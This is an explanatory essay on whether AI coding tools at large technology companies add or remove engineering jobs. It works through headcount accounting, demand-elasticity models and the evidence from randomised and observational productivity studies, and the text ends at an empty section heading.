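# Whether AI productivity gains at large technology companies offset job losses, and what headcount data show

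## What would it mean for productivity gains to offset job losses?

The largest American technology companies now give their engineers AI tools that write software. Coding assistants suggest code or answer questions as a person works, and newer coding agents carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Since 2022 the same companies have also cut tens of thousands of jobs. The question, once asked about looms and tractors, is whether the extra output creates enough work to offset the jobs AI removes. The answer depends a good deal on what "offset" means.

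Meta shows why people disagree about whether productivity gains offset job losses. On its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because engineers had adopted coding agents. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that a single very talented person was starting to finish projects that once needed big teams. Within months Meta was laying off roughly 8,000 people, around a tenth of its staff. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) linked the cut to the soaring cost of AI. Meta's revenue kept growing, to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, up 26% on the year before (Meta, 2026). Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000 in the year to June 2026, while its revenue, according to GeekWire (2026), grew by more than in any earlier year.

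Zuckerberg's remark is consistent with two outcomes. If one person can do a big team's project, the company can move the rest of the team to other projects or lay them off. The Star's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026) raises the suspicion that executives credit AI for layoffs that also have other causes.

The companies at issue are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Apple, plus the large business software companies Oracle and Salesforce where their figures help. All employ many engineers and publish staff numbers, but the totals can mislead. Most of Amazon's employees, for instance, work in warehouses and delivery, so a change in its total may have nothing to do with software.

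### Headcount, hires and separations

Headcount is the number of employees a company reports on a given date, usually excluding contractors and temporary staff. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does much the same in its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*, counting agency workers, outside contractors and consultants at the firm that employs them, regardless of where they work. A company that replaces fifty employees with fifty contractors therefore reports a smaller headcount, even though the same number of people work there.

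Employees arrive through hires and leave through separations, a term that covers every kind of departure. The Bureau sorts separations into quits, layoffs and discharges (which include firing someone for cause), and a remainder of retirements, transfers, deaths and disability. One identity connects them to headcount:

change in headcount = hires − separations

The left side is the net change, or the difference between two headcounts, and the right side holds the gross flows. A headcount is taken at one point in time, whereas flows build up over a period. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out, twelve months of hires add up to an annual total, unlike twelve monthly headcounts. Companies publish gross flows much less often than headcounts, which is a problem because very different flows can produce the same net change.

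Imagine a company with 1,000 engineers, 60 of whom resign or retire in an ordinary year. If it lays off another 100 and hires 200, it ends the year with 1,000 + 200 − 160 = 1,040 engineers. It has grown despite a layoff large enough to make the news. If it instead lays off nobody and hires nobody, the usual 60 people leave and it ends the year with 940. Shrinking by not replacing people who leave by choice is called attrition, and it may never make the news.

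Similarly, Microsoft cut roughly 9,000 jobs in July 2025, two days into its financial year, but its headcount fell by only 5,000 over the whole year. It must therefore have hired about 4,000 more people than left for other reasons.

For engineers alone, the identity needs another term because people move between departments. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has been shifting engineers from product development to customer-facing work, which lowers the number of product engineers without anyone leaving the company. Layoffs can also take months to show up in headcount. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said headcount was over 75,000 at the end of June, which still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs. She expected most of them to drop out of the count by the end of September.

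### Why AI changes tasks before it changes jobs

AI can augment workers, helping them do a task faster or better, or it can replace them on that task. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates the difference with examples from research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Someone who types "translate this into French" has handed the task over, while someone who types "let's write this report together" is still doing part of it. Anthropic's researchers had Claude sort conversations into these two categories and found a roughly even split, with slightly more augmentation. Coding seems to be moving toward replacement. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found coding tasks moving from its chat product, where people worked alongside the model, to more automated workflows that customers build with the model.

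Both words apply to tasks. Economists think in tasks largely because of a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Its basic insight, according to *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025), was that technology substitutes for specific tasks and does not automate whole jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that a job usually combines several tasks. A software engineer writes code, but also reviews colleagues' code, works out what users need and responds when a system fails at night. If an agent takes over writing tests and an assistant speeds up finding bugs, the job remains, with a different mix of tasks.

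Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker* (2026) gives an example of technology changing a job without eliminating it. The blogger used to walk into the library stacks to look up an article, but now uses the internet and checks many more articles than before. By contrast, technology replaced telephone switchboard operators because connecting calls was most of their job, and a machine could do it.

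Engineers are not in that position, but they can still lose their jobs, because a company can combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. Suppose an agent takes over a fifth of the work of each of the invented company's 1,000 engineers. The remaining work would fill 800 jobs. If an assistant instead takes over none of the work but lets each engineer do 25% more, the original workload needs 1,000 ÷ 1.25 = 800 engineers. Augmentation can therefore reduce the number of engineers needed as much as replacement does, so it is not in itself good news for employment.

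Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) are similarly cautious in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, including labour-augmenting and automating technology, and argue that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Their test is whether human expertise becomes more valuable rather than whether people stay employed, but it also implies that helping a worker do an existing task faster does not guarantee that the worker will benefit.

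Displacement is the fall in demand for workers that AI causes, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. In both versions of the example, it comes to 200 jobs if the amount of work stays fixed, but that amount may well change. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025) describes a productivity effect that counteracts displacement: AI lowers a firm's costs, prices may fall, customers buy more, and firms then need more labour for the tasks AI does not do, in the same industry or in others. Entirely new tasks can also add to demand for labour, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says they could even expand employment while some older tasks disappear. In either version of the example, the company would need all 1,000 engineers again if it found 25% more software worth building.

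### Three senses of "offset"

An offset is added demand for labour that makes up for displacement. People use the word in at least three senses, often without noticing which one they mean.

In the first sense, a company's technical headcount (its engineers, researchers and similar staff) is no lower than it would have been without AI. In the second, AI causes no additional layoffs. In the third, people who lose a job or are not hired because of AI find comparable work elsewhere. "Comparable" has no official definition, but similar pay and some use for the person's skills would be a reasonable minimum.

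Suppose that without AI the invented company would have hired 80 engineers, laid off none and lost its usual 60, ending the year with 1,020. The table compares that year with three ways the year might go with AI.

| | Without AI | Cuts and hires | Hiring freeze | Different hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires | 80 | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
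| Resignations and retirements | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Engineers at the end | 1,020 | 1,040 | 940 | 1,020 |
| First sense (headcount) | – | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Second sense (layoffs) | – | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Third sense (workers) | – | Depends on the 100 laid off | Depends on the 80 not hired | Depends on the 80 passed over |

A company that cuts and hires employs more engineers than it would have without AI, but this does not help the 100 people it laid off, who may lack the skills of the 200 it hired. Under the hiring freeze, the company lays off no one but ends up with 80 fewer engineers than it would have had. If the 80 people it would have hired all find equally good jobs at a hospital group or a start-up, productivity gains offset the job losses in the third sense but not the first.

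In the last column, the company hires 80 experienced AI specialists instead of the 80 graduates it would otherwise have hired. Headcount and layoffs are the same as they would have been without AI, so anyone who looks only at those two lines will miss the change. Whether the graduates are worse off depends on whether other employers are hiring.

That is why company records can't show whether productivity gains offset job losses in the third sense. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates the jobs lost when existing firms substitute AI for labour from the jobs that appear in new firms, industries and occupations. The effect on total employment depends on which is larger. The third sense is stricter, because the losses and gains could balance exactly while a laid-off tester in Seattle spends a year out of work and someone else takes the new job.

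### The comparison nobody can observe

The "Without AI" column is a counterfactual. It shows what employment would have been without AI. Although we can make up this figure for an invented company, someone has to estimate it for a real one. Whether productivity gains offset job losses, in any sense of "offset", depends on that estimate.

If the invented company would have grown to 1,100 engineers without AI, then the 1,040 it reaches by cutting and hiring is a shortfall of 60, even though the company grew. If a slump in its market would have shrunk it to 900 without AI, then the 940 left after the hiring freeze is not a shortfall, even though the company shrank. The 6% rise in headcount that Meta reported for 2025 therefore does not show that its productivity gains protected jobs, and Microsoft's later decline of 2% does not show that AI removed any.

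Layoffs need the same treatment, since companies lay people off for many reasons. Meta's layoffs in 2022 and 2023 affected more than 20,000 workers, according to Axios, before coding agents were in wide use. A company's stated reason is some evidence, though it can be hard to interpret. Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, wrote in July 2026 that AI was not directly replacing the roles the company was eliminating, and also that "AI is changing how work gets done". Both statements can be true, because if every engineer gets more done, the company may need fewer people even though AI has not taken over any single role.

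The third sense requires comparing workers' careers with the ones they would have had without AI. Some laid-off engineers end up in worse jobs in any year, with or without AI, so a researcher has to estimate how much worse they do than they otherwise would have. The people a company never hired are even harder to study, because payroll records don't identify them and most will never know they would have been hired.

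The phrase "without AI" is also ambiguous, because these companies sell AI products, spend heavily on AI, and use AI tools in their own work. Meta has been hiring specialists to build its AI products, and a company may cut staff to help pay for AI spending, which goes mostly to data centres and chips. Only the use of AI tools bears directly on productivity. A layoff that pays for a data centre is a consequence of the AI boom, but it can happen without any tool having taken over anyone's task or sped it up. The cleanest comparison would be with a Meta that had the same data centres to pay for and the same AI products to build, but whose engineers wrote code the way they did in 2022. Since no such company exists, the nearest substitute is usually a firm that resembles the adopters but has not adopted the tools itself.

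## When does higher output per engineer mean more engineers, and when fewer?

Suppose AI lets each of the invented company's 1,000 engineers get 25% more done. Whether the company still needs them all depends largely on price, because a program that was too expensive to build last year may be worth building at four-fifths of the cost.

### The simplest case

Suppose engineers' wages are the only cost of making software, and each engineer now produces A times as much as before (1.25 times in the example). If wages stay the same, a unit of software costs 1/A as much to make as it did before (80% in the example). If competition also forces the company to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 20%.

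The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond. If e is 2, a 1% fall in price leads them to buy about 2% more. When the price falls to 1/A of its old level, demand rises to A^e times its old level, as long as e stays constant. Each engineer supplies A times as much, so the company has to divide by A to find how many it needs:

engineers needed = engineers before × A^(e−1)

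If e is 2, demand rises 56% and the company needs 1,250 engineers. If e is 0.5, demand rises only 12% and the company needs 894. If e is 1, demand rises by the same percentage as output per engineer, so the company still needs 1,000. Employment therefore rises only if e is greater than 1.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same rule for cloth. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes the opposite case, a factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the factory fires nine of the workers.

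The size of the productivity gain doesn't determine whether the number of jobs rises or falls. A larger gain creates more jobs when e is above 1 and destroys more when e is below 1. Meta's reported 30% rise in output per engineer is therefore not enough to determine whether Meta needs more engineers or fewer.

### When engineers are only part of the cost

A real software company also pays for servers, sales staff and customer support. If engineering makes up 30% of the cost of a product, making engineering 20% cheaper cuts the product's cost by only about 6%, and customers have much less to respond to. On the other hand, cheaper engineering gives the company a reason to use more of it in place of other things, for instance by writing software that handles support calls. A fuller formula includes both:

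change in log engineers = (s·η + (1−s)·σ − 1) × a

Here a is the logarithm of A. For small changes, logs are close to percentages, and an a of 0.20 means a productivity gain of about 22%. The symbol s is engineering's share of the product's cost, η is the elasticity of demand for the product, and σ measures how easily engineering substitutes for other inputs. A σ of 0 means the company must always combine them in fixed proportions.

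The term s·η measures the extra sales from a cheaper product, and (1−s)·σ measures the shift toward engineering and away from other inputs. Their sum is what Angrist (2024), in the MIT lecture notes *Labor Demand*, calls the fundamental law of factor demand. It gives how much more of an input firms use when its price falls. Here the price of engineering work falls because each engineer does more of it for the same wage. Subtracting 1 converts the amount of work back into a number of people. If engineering is the whole cost, s is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule.

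Take a gain of a = 0.20, with s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5:

η = 1.5: (0.45 + 0.35 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.04

η = 3: (0.90 + 0.35 − 1) × 0.20 = +0.05

Engineering headcount falls by about 4% in the first line and rises by about 5% in the second. It stays the same when η is about 2.2, so engineers can lose jobs even when demand is elastic in the ordinary sense (η above 1). The table gives the break-even η for other combinations.

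| Engineering's share of cost | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The top left corner is where higher output per engineer can mean fewer engineers, because engineering is a small part of the cost and inputs are hard to substitute for one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes the same problem, in which making workers more efficient can reduce employment when the firm needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions and can't expand. The range for σ comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), who in *Automation and New Tasks* cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 within firms and use 0.8 for whole industries. These figures are for substitution between capital and labour in general, and software engineers may be different.

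The formula also works best for small changes. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* points out that the standard derivation wrongly treats cost shares as independent of σ. With σ at 0.5, engineering's share of costs shrinks as engineering gets cheaper. If output per engineer doubled, that share would fall from 30% to about 23%, and the break-even demand elasticity for the next gain would rise from 2.2 to about 2.7.

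Another weakness of the formula is that it holds wages fixed. A company that wants more engineers may have to raise pay, which would limit job growth, while falling pay would soften a decline in jobs. The formula also leaves out the cost of the AI tools.

### Who keeps the savings

The analysis so far assumes that the company passes every saving on to customers. The large technology companies have market power, but that alone doesn't invalidate the result. Angrist's notes show that a monopolist charges more and employs fewer people than competing firms would, but this concerns the level of employment rather than how employment changes when costs fall. If demand has a constant elasticity, the monopolist's markup is a fixed percentage of cost, so a 6% fall in cost still becomes a 6% fall in price.

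A company that keeps part of the saving as profit needs fewer engineers than one that passes it all on to customers. With a straight-line demand curve, for example, a monopolist lowers its price by only half of any reduction in unit cost. If half of the percentage fall in cost reaches the price, η counts for half as much in the formula. An η of 3 then has the effect of 1.5, and the company cuts its number of engineers by 4% instead of increasing it by 5%. The break-even η doubles to about 4.3.

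This reasoning fits free products poorly. Most people use Instagram and Google Search for free, so cheaper engineering can't lower the price they pay. Companies can instead use the savings to build more features or better advertising tools, and the relevant elasticity is then how much extra revenue those bring in. That could be large or small, and it can't be estimated from how users respond to a price cut.

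A single company usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can take customers from rivals. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of how a coding assistant affected hiring, Raymond and Dillon (2026) warn that if adopters expand at competitors' expense, the adopters' figures will make the effect on the whole market look better than it is. A company could pass the headcount test for an offset while its rivals' engineers lose their jobs.

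### Replacing tasks or speeding up people

The formulas above treat AI as making each engineer faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo object to modelling automation this way. In their model, production consists of many tasks, each done by either labour or capital (which includes software), and automation moves tasks from labour to capital. Employers' total spending on wages equals the value they produce multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation raises that value but lowers labour's share.

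Handing tasks to machines shrinks labour's share (the displacement effect) but also lowers costs and raises output (the productivity effect). The gain may not outweigh the loss. New tasks that people do better than machines bring labour back in (the reinstatement effect), and in the model these always raise demand for labour. Checking code written by agents is a plausible example of such a task.

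The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. Suppose that, at the invented company, engineers are the only cost apart from the AI, and e is 2. In one case, an assistant makes each engineer 25% more productive at negligible cost. In the other, an agent takes over a fifth of the work, but running it costs 90% of the wages it saves.

| | Cheap assistant | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
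| Output per engineer | +25% | +25% |
| Cost of a unit of software | −20% | −2% |
| Demand for software | +56% | +4% |
| Engineers needed (from 1,000) | 1,250 | 833 |

Output per engineer rises by 25% in both columns, but employment rises by a quarter in one and falls by a sixth in the other. The expensive agent is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so technology", one just good enough to replace people but not good enough to save much money. They suggest that so-so technologies, such as automated customer service, threaten jobs more than brilliant inventions do.

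If the agent cost almost nothing, the two columns would converge as long as people still did four-fifths of the work on every new program, which they might not. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where firms can fill positions with AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 points, although the simple rule would predict more jobs. Most of that loss comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. At an elasticity of 4, the rise is only 0.7 points. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases, but firms that can grow use it to fill new positions, while those that can't put it into existing ones. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that when AI competes for jobs, elasticity must be well above 1 for productivity gains to add jobs.

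New tasks have not always kept up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced US demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47% a year. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share of income that input prices don't explain, so some of what they attribute to automation may have other causes, such as weaker competition.

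The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks AI takes over and how many. Automating a few tasks frees time for the rest of the job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) find in their model that this can soften or even reverse the fall in demand for labour, but that automating most of an occupation cuts demand sharply. Imas gives one reason, using a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of how well the worker does each task. If a machine takes over two of ten tasks and does them as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 25% more time on each of the other eight. Because quality multiplies across tasks, output rises by much more than 25%. Once the machine does all ten, the worker has no tasks left to spend more time on.

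Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, add that an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks becomes more productive whichever tasks it loses, but its employment and pay can move in opposite directions. If the expert tasks disappear, more people can do the job, so employment grows and wages stagnate or fall. The number of taxi drivers in the US grew to about three and a half times its 1980 level by 2018, and their wages slipped relative to other workers' after 2000. If the simpler tasks disappear, the job goes to fewer, better-paid people, as with proofreaders, whose numbers fell by 60% over the same period. It isn't obvious whether coding is an expert task or a simple one. Writing a routine function is simple work for a senior engineer, but it was the expertise that got a graduate hired. Autor and Thompson's model also assumes elastic demand, so it can't show whether demand for software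 will keep up with productivity.

### Why demand for a product can run out

The elasticity of demand for a product can change over time. Jobs in textiles, steel and car making grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, but later declined. The US cotton and synthetic cloth industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, according to Bessen. Trade explains some of the decline, but Bessen attributes most of the change to demand, and gives rough estimates of its elasticity near the start and end of each industry's history.

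| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation starts from the fact that people have many uses for cloth and value each one differently. They will pay almost any price for a first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. Customers buy cloth for every use they value above its price. When cloth is expensive, many uses are worth slightly less than the price, so a small price cut creates a lot of new demand. Once cloth is cheap, most people already have even their curtains, so further price cuts add little demand.

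Bessen proves that, for several common distributions of these values, elasticity falls below 1 as the price drops. In the simplest case, elasticity is proportional to price. If demand for software followed that rule and started with an elasticity of 2, engineering jobs would grow by about 36% while output per engineer doubled, and every further gain would reduce jobs. The decline would start sooner if the technology improved quickly.

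The model closely fits the history of the three industries, but smooth trends over a century or two are not hard to fit, and the model leaves out substitutes and entirely new products. Software may also differ from cloth because developers keep inventing new uses for it. But the cotton industry also grew for a long time, and a weaver in 1850 would have had little reason to expect that growth to end.

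### Engineers, coal and horses

People who expect AI to create jobs for engineers often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Watt's more efficient steam engine had increased Britain's use of coal, and called it "a confusion of ideas" to expect greater efficiency to reduce it. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has applied the idea to AI, with labour in place of coal. The programmer Willison (2024) had already raised the possibility that cheaper code would create so much demand for custom software that employers would want more software engineers.

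The Jevons paradox is the case of the simple rule where e is greater than 1. Continuations' *Philosophy Mondays*, which criticises using the paradox to dismiss worries about jobs, gives the example of cars that become 10% more fuel efficient. If people then drive 25% more, they burn about 14% more fuel (1.25 ÷ 1.10). If they drive only 5% more, they burn about 5% less. The efficiency gain alone doesn't determine whether fuel use rises or falls, and saying that "Jevons applies" to software assumes the elasticity that one would need to show. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) more carefully treats the paradox as a heuristic and leaves the size of the response as an empirical question.

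Elastic demand isn't enough. Technology must also be a poor substitute for the worker, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). (The σ above covers substitution between engineering and things like sales and servers, which helped engineers when it was easy. Easy substitution of technology for engineers hurts them.) Jevons's engines had to burn coal, so more steam power meant more coal. But if an agent can build a small program alone, more such programs need not mean more engineers. Jayatillake makes a similar objection in *Jevons Inversion*, that people who invoke the paradox usually assume the same workers will do the extra work.

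Steam engines increased demand for coal but replaced horses. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, Brad DeLong (2026) describes how the unit of horsepower came from measuring a horse as it walked in circles to turn a mill wheel, so that a salesman could promise an engine would do the work of so many horses. Demand for power grew enormously, and the mills met it with engines. DeLong thinks programmers have been more like the coal than the horses, and calls programming a Jevons story "so far".

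### Is there enough software left to build?

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), Bessen calculates that output per US software developer grew 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades, while real software output grew by about 9.3% a year. Because output grew faster than productivity, the number of developers rose. Output per developer had already risen 150% since 2003 without shrinking the profession, and Bessen sees no reason why another 50% increase should.

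This is good evidence that demand for software has grown quickly, but weaker evidence that demand is elastic. Bessen measures productivity as output divided by developers, so whenever the number of developers grows, output must outpace productivity, whatever the cause. Dividing 9.3 by 6.0 gives about 1.6, but that would be an elasticity only if falling costs had caused all the growth. Rising incomes, the move to cloud computing and the AI boom itself would also have increased demand, and some of that increase would have happened without new coding tools.

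Software backlogs, like Bessen's figures, suggest that demand for software is elastic. Most software teams keep a long list of features and fixes that nobody has had time for. In Bessen's model, elasticity is high when many uses are worth slightly less than the current price, and a long backlog of nearly worthwhile projects resembles that situation. But a backlog doesn't show how much each item is worth. If half the items would lose money even if the code were free, because someone still has to maintain them and train users, the backlog overstates demand.

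Sceptics focus on these other costs. In *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, the technology writer Jim Rutt considers a manufacturer with 50 employees and no custom software. It has nobody who can specify what a program should do or manage the project, and cheaper code doesn't change that. Mike Grouchy, quoted in Schmidt's (2026) survey of the debate, worries about "more software than our organizations can safely operate, secure, and maintain", although he also considers demand nearly infinite. Schmidt lists Madhavi Venkatesan among the economists who reject the Jevons comparison altogether. Imas considers either outcome possible, and warns of large layoffs in any sector whose customers don't absorb the extra output.

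Bessen expects trouble if people stop wanting new or improved software, or if machines can make it without any human labour. Either could happen in some markets before others. An established product with a billion users may have few improvements left that would bring in much money, even while hospitals and factories still lack much of the software they want. If Rutt's manufacturer eventually gets its custom program, it may hire an engineer or pay a local contractor, which would add to the demand for engineers without adding to headcount at Microsoft or Meta.

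## How much more do engineers produce with AI?

The invented company's engineers each get 25% more done with AI. The best-known field experiments on real engineers found nearly the same gain, 26%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. However, they tested an autocomplete tool from 2022 and 2023. A later trial found that AI slowed developers down, while many technical workers now think it has tripled their speed. Better tools explain part of the disagreement, and differences in what people count as output explain a good deal of it.

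### Experiments with coding assistants

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues published the first widely cited estimate in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave a random 45 of them the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server that passed twelve automatic tests, and faster work earned more pay. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects consistent with the data) ran from 21% to 89%.

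Engineers using Copilot took 56% less time, which means they did 2.3 times as much per hour. People usually quote this as "56% faster", which understates the gain. But the task was small, self-contained and close to a textbook exercise, while most engineers spend their days changing large programs that other people wrote. Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

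In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company had given Copilot to some developers, chosen at random, before others. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that someone merges into the product once they pass review.

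Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The estimated increase was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are imprecise partly because take-up was low. Only 8.5% of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but by April Microsoft had also given the control group access.

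The 26% therefore applies to people who took up Copilot because the company offered it to them. A simpler comparison, which ignored the random assignment and tracked how output changed as people adopted the tool, gave only 6%. The randomised figure is more trustworthy, but the wide gap is a reason for caution about studies without random assignment.

Accenture also started a second experiment but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The researchers had to guess which participants had used Copilot, and they estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%. Less experienced developers gained most from Copilot, so it is surprising that junior hiring has since fallen at firms that adopt AI.

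### METR's trials and the missing tasks

A developer can raise the number of pull requests by splitting the same work into more of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial to avoid this problem. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already contributed to. After the developers described each task, random assignment determined whether they could use AI on it. The trial measured the time they reported spending, including revisions after review, so longer code or smaller pull requests could not improve the result.

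Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the setting was hard for the AI of early 2025. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well after working on them for five years on average. More than half had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them chose. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant now, because many of the larger claims about AI still rest on people's impressions.

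In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The original group's estimate changed from a slowdown to an 18% speedup in the follow-up. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged", as if the 18% were a second slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes "material acceleration" to recent models, in contrast to the early-2025 ones. But both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so its data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

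METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because the trial was missing some of the work that AI helps with most. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, the whole list takes 55 hours instead of 100, a saving of 45%. But if she submits only the first five, the trial would measure a saving of 10%. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants never finished tasks they had to do without AI, and others struggled to report their hours because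 they worked on something else while an agent ran.

The refusals are some evidence that AI helps, but they don't show how much. The developers in the first trial also thought the tool was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Some of these studies measured time and others measured output, so the table converts all the results to the change in output for the same working time.

| Randomised study | Tool | Estimate | 95% interval |
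|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | +126% | +27% to +809% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | −16% | −28% to −2% |
| METR, returning developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | +22% | −8% to +61% |
| METR, new recruits | Newer tools, from August 2025 | +4% | −8% to +18% |

### What coding agents have added

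The most informative study of 2026's agents comes from inside Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed the company's rollout of Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It compared the output of engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 with an estimate of what they would have produced without them, based on the records of colleagues who never used the agents. By late April, the adopters had merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

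The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap widely, so it did not clearly fade. Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% came on top of whatever that older assistant had added.

Nobody assigned the agents at random, which is the main reason to doubt the result. Engineers who rush to try a new tool may differ from their colleagues, and may have had busy months ahead anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the method with a made-up start date in October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1%. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out something else that changed for the adopters in January. They also restricted the sample to people who were already merging code regularly, so Microsoft's total output may have risen by much less than 24%. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns one of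 the two agents, and they disclose this.

Heavier use went with larger gains. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. Daily use would not necessarily raise everyone's output by 50%, since people may turn to agents most in weeks full of small, easy changes.

A stronger model does not necessarily make engineers much more productive. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software problems. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of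 pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which includes zero.

That share was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling, and Hua checked it across six other model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This suggests that higher test scores lead to more finished work slowly, if at all, but it isn't evidence against agents themselves, because everyone in the study had a capable model throughout. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. If that is right, some of the gain from newer models will arrive only when people start delegating harder work.

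There are signs that engineers at OpenAI produce more with AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many hours' worth of work 41 contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did each day. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive, because it doesn't know how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI. People who build a coding agent are also likely to be unusually good at using one.

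### Why rewrites are a favourable case

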